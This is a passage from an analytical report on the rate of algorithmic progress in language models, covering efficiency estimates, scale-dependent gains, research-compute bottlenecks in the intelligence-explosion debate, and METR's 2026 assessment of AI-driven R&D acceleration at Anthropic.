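| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Many benchmarks, frontier models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on date and compute | Many benchmarks | 20x | 7x–40x |
| MIRI, median | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x–30,000x across scores |

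### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing level of capability falls after some model first reaches it. That rate helps predict how soon smaller companies can copy today's best systems. Forecasting the best systems themselves requires a different rate, which is how quickly better methods improve the most capable model that a given budget can produce. Catch-up is usually faster, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and may know how the leader got there.

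A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a more than thirtyfold gain. But nobody could have made DistilBERT if Google had not first trained BERT, and distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the one it imitates. Distillation also cannot be the whole explanation for high estimated rates of algorithmic progress, because Ho and colleagues found a rate of 6x without the models they knew to be distilled and 5x with them.

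Catch-up also looks faster when the first model to reach a given level of performance was trained inefficiently. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. The gap mainly reflects a difference in the quality of the two companies' methods at the time.

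The choice of test also affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. Either would make later models look more efficient than they are. Shah argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of the compute needed for a given level of performance, because reasoning models also rely on inference compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoided these problems by measuring the loss, but the loss does not capture the gains from post-training.

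Companies' own estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains from running chips closer to their rated speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that he was counting some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their rated speed. The company buys more chips, coordination problems cut the speed to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5x gain in efficiency, but an estimate of compute growth that counts every new chip at 60% of its rated speed already includes that gain.

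Anson Ho, lead author on both language-model studies in the table, writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess for overall progress, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The evidence supports a rate of several-fold a year, but not any particular number.

### Better data

Better training data counts as algorithmic progress too. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of it. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, pay experts to write material, and use existing models to generate more. Millidge adds that changes to the algorithms themselves, such as new attention designs and new rules for adjusting a network's parameters, seem to have become more important again.

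Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0x, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x.

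If the two gains were independent, making both changes would produce a 44x gain. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying their separately measured gains would overstate progress.

Patel and Han's annual rate is about half the 3x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, perhaps partly because the budgets were small. Many changes to training recipes keep very large runs from failing, so small experiments can't measure their benefit. Filtering data, by contrast, probably matters most for small models, which have little room to store anything useless. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which claims that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The 12.0x for data and 3.7x for recipes are therefore not reliable estimates of what each contributes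 at the frontier. Patel and Han also did not test text written by AI models, which developers now use widely.

Karpathy's nanochat provides a rougher check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from software tuned to the hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so they show only that such a split is possible.

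### Gains that grow with compute

To see what a scale-dependent improvement does to these measurements, suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method and an old one are equally good at 10^18 FLOP, and that the new method's gain grows as compute to the power 0.2. With a million times more compute, the gain is

(10^6)^0.2 = 10^1.2 ≈ 16

The developer is now 16 times more efficient than it would have been with the old method, though it has had no new ideas since the first day. Someone who compared its latest model with the old method every year would still record steady algorithmic progress.

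Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, set out to find which improvements made up the 22,000x. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gains were modest:

| Component | What it does | Largest gain measured |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how each unit in the network responds to its input | 1.17x |
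| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers passing through the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05x |
| Optimiser | Turns errors into adjustments | 1.67x |

The gains also overlapped. When the team reverted four of these components together (all except the optimiser), efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The mismatch makes the car worse than either the old engine or the old car would suggest, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

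Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total at this small scale was about 76x, which left a gap of about 290x to explain.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of −0.089, close to that of the modern one. Most refinements since 2017 therefore seem to help by about the same factor at every scale, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

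Based on the scaling exponents, lowering the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times more compute with a transformer, because (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093) ≈ 27, and about 98 times more with an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by 98/27, or about 3.6x, between the two points. This is consistent with the gains Gundlach and colleagues report, 7.9x at the higher loss and 29x at the lower one, which differ by a factor of about 3.7. They estimate a gain of about 77x at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

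Their other scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. They calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule, but did not test this by experiment. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team studied and increasingly different results at larger scales.

Extended to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the estimates are as follows.

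| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations would give a gain of only about 20x. Large developers have therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than small ones.

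The results also imply that progress since the transformer has been slow. Multiplying the last two gains gives less than 10x for all the improvements in the study between 2017 and 2023, or under 1.5x a year. Patel and Han's figure for training recipes is equivalent to 1.24x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates about 1.3x a year for the core learning algorithm, but it relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues, so it adds little independent support. If these numbers are about right, the faster rates in the published estimates must come mostly from data, post-training and the transformer's advantage, which grows with scale.

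### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but points out how far it extrapolates. The first version of the paper used experiments below 10^18 FLOP to estimate gains at 10^23 FLOP. The estimate was more than 20,000x, almost exactly the figure it was meant to explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this match as suspicious because the study left out several things that should have contributed, such as methods for handling long texts. The gains it did include should therefore have added up to less than the total.

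In the current version, revised in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and reach 3,360x, which is 6.5 times less than the 22,000x. They suggest that data, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small improvements could account for the difference. The extrapolation still covers about four orders of magnitude in compute.

The revision also tests how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. Making the difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Holding the other constant in the power law fixed instead gives totals from 17x to over 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total in every case, so the claim that a few changes dominate is much more reliable than any estimate of their size.

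The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence, because Gundlach and colleagues may have chosen settings that put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs. Poor settings have misled researchers before. For a long time they thought that SGD, an older optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tuned the learning rate for both designs and checked that an LSTM with two layers did worse than their version with one. The power laws also fit the data closely, and random error in the exponents is at most 0.001. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

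The 3.7x estimate for the Chinchilla rule uses the exponents that Hoffmann's team originally published, which Besiroglu and colleagues later showed to be wrong. It also assumes that developers had previously followed Kaplan's advice, which is uncertain for many models. Neither problem affects the main conclusion much, because this step is only 16% of the total.

Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. They assume a constant gain of 2x from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of a large network. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though one puts it at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reward it for doing so.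 No one has yet measured how reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

Scale dependence does not explain all of the progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that need larger training runs. But the benefits of better data may also depend on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

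### Why the credit is hard to divide

The training compute of notable models grew about 4x a year while methods also improved. A later model nearly always has both more compute and newer methods, so it is hard to tell from released models what either would have done alone.

The figures from Ho and colleagues show how much compute's share of progress depends on the estimate of k, even when the released models and their scores are the same. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 capability units a year. Compute grows 5x a year, which contributes k × ln 5, or 1.61k. If k is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, compute supplies 0.32 units, or 59% of the total. If k is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1, it supplies 0.19 units, or 35%.

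More precise estimates of k would narrow that range. They would not settle how to divide a scale-dependent gain, because such a gain needs both the method and the compute. Take the invented method again, with a gain that grows from 1 to 16 as compute rises a million-fold. Effective compute has grown 16-million-fold, or by 7.2 factors of ten. There are at least three ways to divide the credit:

- If the developer adopts the new method first, nothing changes at the original scale. All 7.2 factors of ten arrive as compute grows, so algorithms get 0%.
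- If the developer scales up the old method first, compute supplies 6 factors of ten. The switch then supplies the other 1.2, so algorithms get 17%.
- Averaging over the two orders gives algorithms 8%. Epoch AI used an averaging rule of this kind, called a Shapley decomposition, for its figures on image recognition.

All three correctly describe the same history, but they are useful for different questions. The first is the relevant one for what would have happened if compute had not grown.

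Forethought asked that question about the first version of the *Origin* paper. The paper's figures imply that efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but 155x with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Even that smaller gain comes almost entirely from one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

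The rate of progress also depends on the method it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. The developer's efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. A high rate measured against a method from 2012 therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer who already uses transformers will see any improvement next year.

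Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress raises b but does not change k, so it gives the same capability gain at every scale. They say this may be wrong and that they lacked the data to test it. Testing it would require comparing how much capability rises at very different fixed compute budgets, and there are too few frontier models at each budget.

### What better evidence would look like

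To separate the effects of compute and methods, researchers would have to vary them independently, testing old methods with large compute budgets and new methods with small ones. They would have to tune each combination equally carefully and cover many orders of magnitude of compute. Patel and Han's grid does this for recipes and data, but only up to 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues did the same for LSTMs and transformers at even smaller scales.

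Filling the most important gap would not be very expensive. Training an LSTM with 1.3×10^22 FLOP would replace the paper's longest extrapolation with a measurement. This would take about 3,600 hours on an H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s. At about $3 an hour, the price implied by the cost of nanochat, it would cost about $11,000. The real cost would be many times higher, because LSTMs use modern chips poorly and the team would need repeated runs to find good settings. It would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight older chips.

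Testing post-training would be harder, because a fair comparison would have to control for the pretrained model, the choice of problems and the amount of inference compute, all of which affect the results. Epoch AI calls the rate of progress in post-training one of the main open problems, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it.

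## Whether finding better algorithms itself requires compute

A better algorithm saves compute, but finding it and showing that it works also takes compute. If that research needs many chips, a shortage slows algorithmic progress as well as training. Algorithms could keep improving even if the supply of chips stopped growing, provided the research needs little compute.

### How researchers test an idea

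A researcher with an idea for a better training method first compares a small network trained with it to one trained without it, which may take a few hours on a few chips. If the change helps, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. She also has to check that the change still helps when combined with other recent changes. The few ideas that pass these tests go into derisking runs, which are large trial runs before a final training run.

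Developers pay for the later stages because small tests can mislead. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had enough memory without it, so it seemed to offer little. Memory ran short as models grew, and developers later used multi-query attention in several large models.

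A University of Chicago group that includes Josephson looked for this pattern in its own experiments. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes, with and without various published methods. Three methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5x. Methods they expected to help only at large scale made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline. A team that could run only the smallest test would have rejected them. However, the experiment did not go beyond this break-even point, so the group relies on other people's published results for the large gains at higher compute.

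Each larger test needs more chips at once, so researchers have to wait for them. Suppose an idea takes two weeks to program, six weeks to run at increasingly large sizes, and eight weeks of waiting for chips (these numbers are invented). Programming ten times faster would shorten the sixteen weeks by 11%, while having enough chips to eliminate the wait would cut them in half. Researchers can work on other ideas while they wait, but if everyone does that, the number of ideas tested in a year depends mainly on the number of chips.

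### Waiting for chips at Google

Google designs its own AI chips and supplies them to other companies, yet its own researchers have to wait for them. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes why one of them, Andrew Dai, left. In the summer of 2025, Dai found that Gemini, Google's main model, could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game, and neither could rival models. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found a startup, Elorian. Dai also recalled that Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

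The shortage also affects which ideas people try. According to Dai, researchers who want more compute now choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, thought Google was giving post-training too little compute. He and a colleague left in 2024 to found a company because they expected reinforcement learning to be the next major area of progress, and OpenAI's first reasoning model supported that view the same year. Google's managers may simply have judged the idea less promising than he did. But a shortage makes such misjudgements more harmful, because researchers can't get the chips to test ideas that managers doubt.

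Most of these people run startups that compete with Google for staff, and they are explaining their decisions to leave. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said, "We are compute constrained in the near term."

Google offered Anna Goldie more compute to stay, but she left. She says her company, which has raised $335 million, has found about as much as Google had offered. A small company with money could get chips, so part of the problem at Google was how it allocated them. Her story and Dai's show that researchers value compute enough to change jobs over it, but not whether cleverer research could have made up for its absence.

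### What developers spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, based on press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion a year for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute. It combined research and training because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

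Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026) put the total for all released models at 9.6% of the $5 billion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

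OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other development work for every dollar on a final run. Some of that went to generating training data with existing models and to models it never released, so experiments made up less than 90% of the spending. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Even with these deductions, OpenAI evidently thought testing was worth more than the larger final runs it could have bought with the same money.

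### The compute behind past discoveries

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI asked how much compute earlier discoveries had taken. He listed 36 methods used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each method whose original paper gave enough detail, he added up the compute used in that paper's experiments. The last column below converts his totals into time on one H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

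| Method | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9×10^18 | 2.5 hours |
| Transformer | Provides the basic network design | 4×10^19 | 11 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in the network in a stable range | 1.4×10^20 | 38 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up part of the transformer's arithmetic | 6.2×10^20 | 7 days |

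A quarter of the methods needed almost no FLOP to develop. They carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody has to train a full model to check the result. Some still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett calculated that about half of the 36 methods would have been possible if nobody had been able to use more than eight H100s or more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. But among methods that needed substantial compute, the amount grew by about 2.5x a year. If that trend continues, the typical discovery in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Frontier training compute has been growing about twice as fast, so discoveries now take less compute relative to training the models that use them.

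These totals leave out failed experiments. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, and each takes the same compute to test, the search takes ten times the compute that the successful paper reports. Barnett also left out later tests at large scale, discoveries that companies kept secret, and post-training. On the other hand, the researchers used the compute they had and might have managed with less.

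Josephson draws a much less optimistic lesson from the same history, arguing that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. He suggests that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain came from methods that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute most progress between 2017 and 2023 to scale-dependent improvements. But small experiments can still reveal the benefit of a method whose largest gains come at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues' own figures show this for the transformer, the most important item on Josephson's list. The smaller of the first two transformers beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system using 3.3×10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7×10^19, less than a twentieth of the compute. The transformer's run would take an H100 about an hour.

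Multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts models fit Josephson's argument better. The record as a whole suggests that coming up with a good idea and showing that it has promise has often taken little compute. Most of the compute goes into finding out which promising ideas still work in a frontier model.

### The production function and its ceiling

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. For AI research, a common choice is

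R = [s L^r + (1 − s) K^r]^(1/r)

R is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour, human or artificial, and K is research compute. All three equal 1 today. The weight s sets how much labour matters relative to compute at the start, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − r), so when r is negative, σ is below 1 and labour and compute are complements.

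Suppose compute stays at K = 1 while labour grows without limit. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to

R = (1 − s)^(1/r)

With s = 0.5 and r = −0.4, this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress at most about 5.7 times as fast as today. With r = −0.2 the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, and at r = 0 there is no ceiling.

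| r | σ | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |

Whether r is −0.4 or 0 makes little difference for a tenfold increase in labour, but for very large increases it matters more than anything else in the formula. The data that could be used to estimate r come from small changes. The weight s is also uncertain. If labour has a weight of one third instead of one half, the ceiling falls from 5.7x to 2.8x when r is −0.4, and from 32x to 7.6x when r is −0.2.

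The ceiling also assumes that research compute stays fixed, but it has been growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In this formula, tripling research compute triples the ceiling. Artificial researchers also need chips to run, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs them and the compute for their experiments as separate possible bottlenecks. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory can add artificial researchers only by taking chips from other uses or by running each one on less compute.

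### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI developers themselves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

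ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so the slope of a line through the data is an estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58. When wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. On this estimate the two inputs are strong substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. Perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier models they hope to improve, and those models keep growing. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford:

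E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If they learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the frontier compute as from a full one, x is 1,000. The compute used in training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments achieves nothing.

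The second estimate is weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes E, so companies cannot appear to buy more or fewer near-frontier experiments as the price changes, and the estimate of σ is almost bound to be low. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason. A different fraction would give the same σ as long as it was constant, but Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the fraction varies. Other development work cost about nine times as much as final runs at OpenAI, and about three and a half times as much at MiniMax.

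The first estimate also has problems. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call their results qualitatively similar across such checks, but compute and research labor are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With s = 0.5, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325x. The data are not enough to determine whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements in AI research.

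### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

The argument over these numbers is mostly about a software intelligence explosion. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms, which make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, so progress speeds up without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone would be enough to start an explosion.

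Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a historical reason to expect compute to limit software progress. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Epoch adds that software progress may not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. The similar rates are weak evidence, because growing budgets and staff could have sped up both.

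Epoch considered the production function in a later post, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought quotes in his reply. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to r of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

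### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson first objects to borrowing the figure of −0.4 from other industries. Economists' estimates for those industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2x to 100x. The estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They are also based on adding more workers, while AI researchers might become smarter and faster too. These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish the true figure.

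Davidson also cites evidence that inputs replace each other more easily in the long run. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this happens because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. It may take longer, since the new ways of working would need testing on the same limited supply of chips.

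His central claim is that research needs experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But the number of useful experiments doesn't double if the useful ones are those near the frontier. Better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable for the same compute, so, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of full-sized runs a laboratory has enough compute for stays the same.

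Davidson answers that researchers can learn from smaller and smaller experiments. The history of the transformer supports him, and so does the slower growth of the compute behind Barnett's discoveries. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at the leading laboratories, far more than independent researchers can use. The mathematics also limits Davidson's answer, because a constant x raises the number of useful experiments once and leaves σ unchanged. To get past the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

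Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. If researchers learn something from one experiment in ten today, choosing perfectly would make the same chips at most ten times as productive. Stopping bad runs early brings a further limited gain. These gains could transform the field for a year or two, but they would then run out while new ideas kept getting harder to find, as Davidson's imaginary sceptic points out.

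His stronger argument is that over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have made up for some of the loss.

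Another way to test r = −0.4 is to consider a laboratory with a thousandth of today's research compute and a tenth of today's researchers, roughly as things might have stood some years ago. If the two inputs matter equally today, the formula implies that an unlimited number of extra researchers would have sped up its work by only about 45%. Yet AI companies were competing hard for researchers long before they had today's chips. With r = −0.2, the possible speed-up is about fivefold, which is more plausible. Defenders of a bottleneck can reply that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less than raw compute, but they then have to answer Davidson's argument from the past decade.

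Davidson also finds the low ceilings themselves implausible. He cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. That is above the 5.7x limit that r = −0.4 implies for unlimited labour. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the rest of his view comes from his own reasoning and conversations with researchers.

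He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not hold back an explosion until its later stages. The table supports him for the first hundredfold increase in labour, which gives 6x at one end of his range and 10x at the other. But a thousandfold increase gives 10x and 32x, a wider gap. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%, and is not sure how much he and Epoch disagree.

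### Compute can matter without a ceiling

Davidson says that at r = 0 the returns to research look comfortably high enough for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill dispute this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They ask how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort doubles. The feedback loop speeds up if efficiency more than doubles and dies away if it less than doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, which would be enough for the loop to speed up.

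Those figures assume that all the inputs grow together. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on researchers. At r = 0, effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), so doubling labour alone is worth a third of a doubling of effort. Dividing the estimates by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop dies away even though there is no ceiling. The estimates have very wide margins of error, and the two-thirds share is partly a guess. Even so, Davidson's argument needs both an r close to zero and a large enough weight on labour.

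Ho and Whitfill think more statistics on past progress will add little, and propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the improvements they find. The budgets would have to be very different. With s = 0.5, a team with a tenth of the usual compute would achieve 24% of the usual progress if r is −0.4 and 32% if r is 0, a difference that chance could easily hide. With a hundredth of the compute, the figures would be 4% and 10%. Someone would also have to pay for a frontier training run to learn whether the discoveries made with little compute still work at the frontier.

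## The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 and what caused it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, but nobody has done this yet. The nearest thing to a test is Anthropic's expansion of the other input, research labour, in 2026, when it put AI systems to work on its own research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in August the company had more than 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing research and engineering at any one time. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude "led" 26% of its R&D, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and staff worked with Claude on about 90% of what they did. If extra labour can make up for limited compute, Anthropic's models should have begun to improve faster. METR sent a small team into the company to find out whether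 they had.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

The METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about fifteen members of staff. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The data METR could use included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, headcount, training compute, and spending on AI agents, according to a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models are especially useful because they extend the record beyond what outsiders can see. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

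In return for this access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted material. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Readers must largely rely on METR's expert judgment for its public conclusions about causes, because they cannot check much of the evidence.

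### How large the speed-up was

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect a change of pace, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits two straight lines that meet at a bend, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed.

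For Anthropic's models, METR put the ratio at 1.9 since October 2025. One year at the new rate is therefore worth almost two at the old one. Other ways of analysing the data gave different answers:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7x |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
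| METR, with other choices in the benchmark analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4x |
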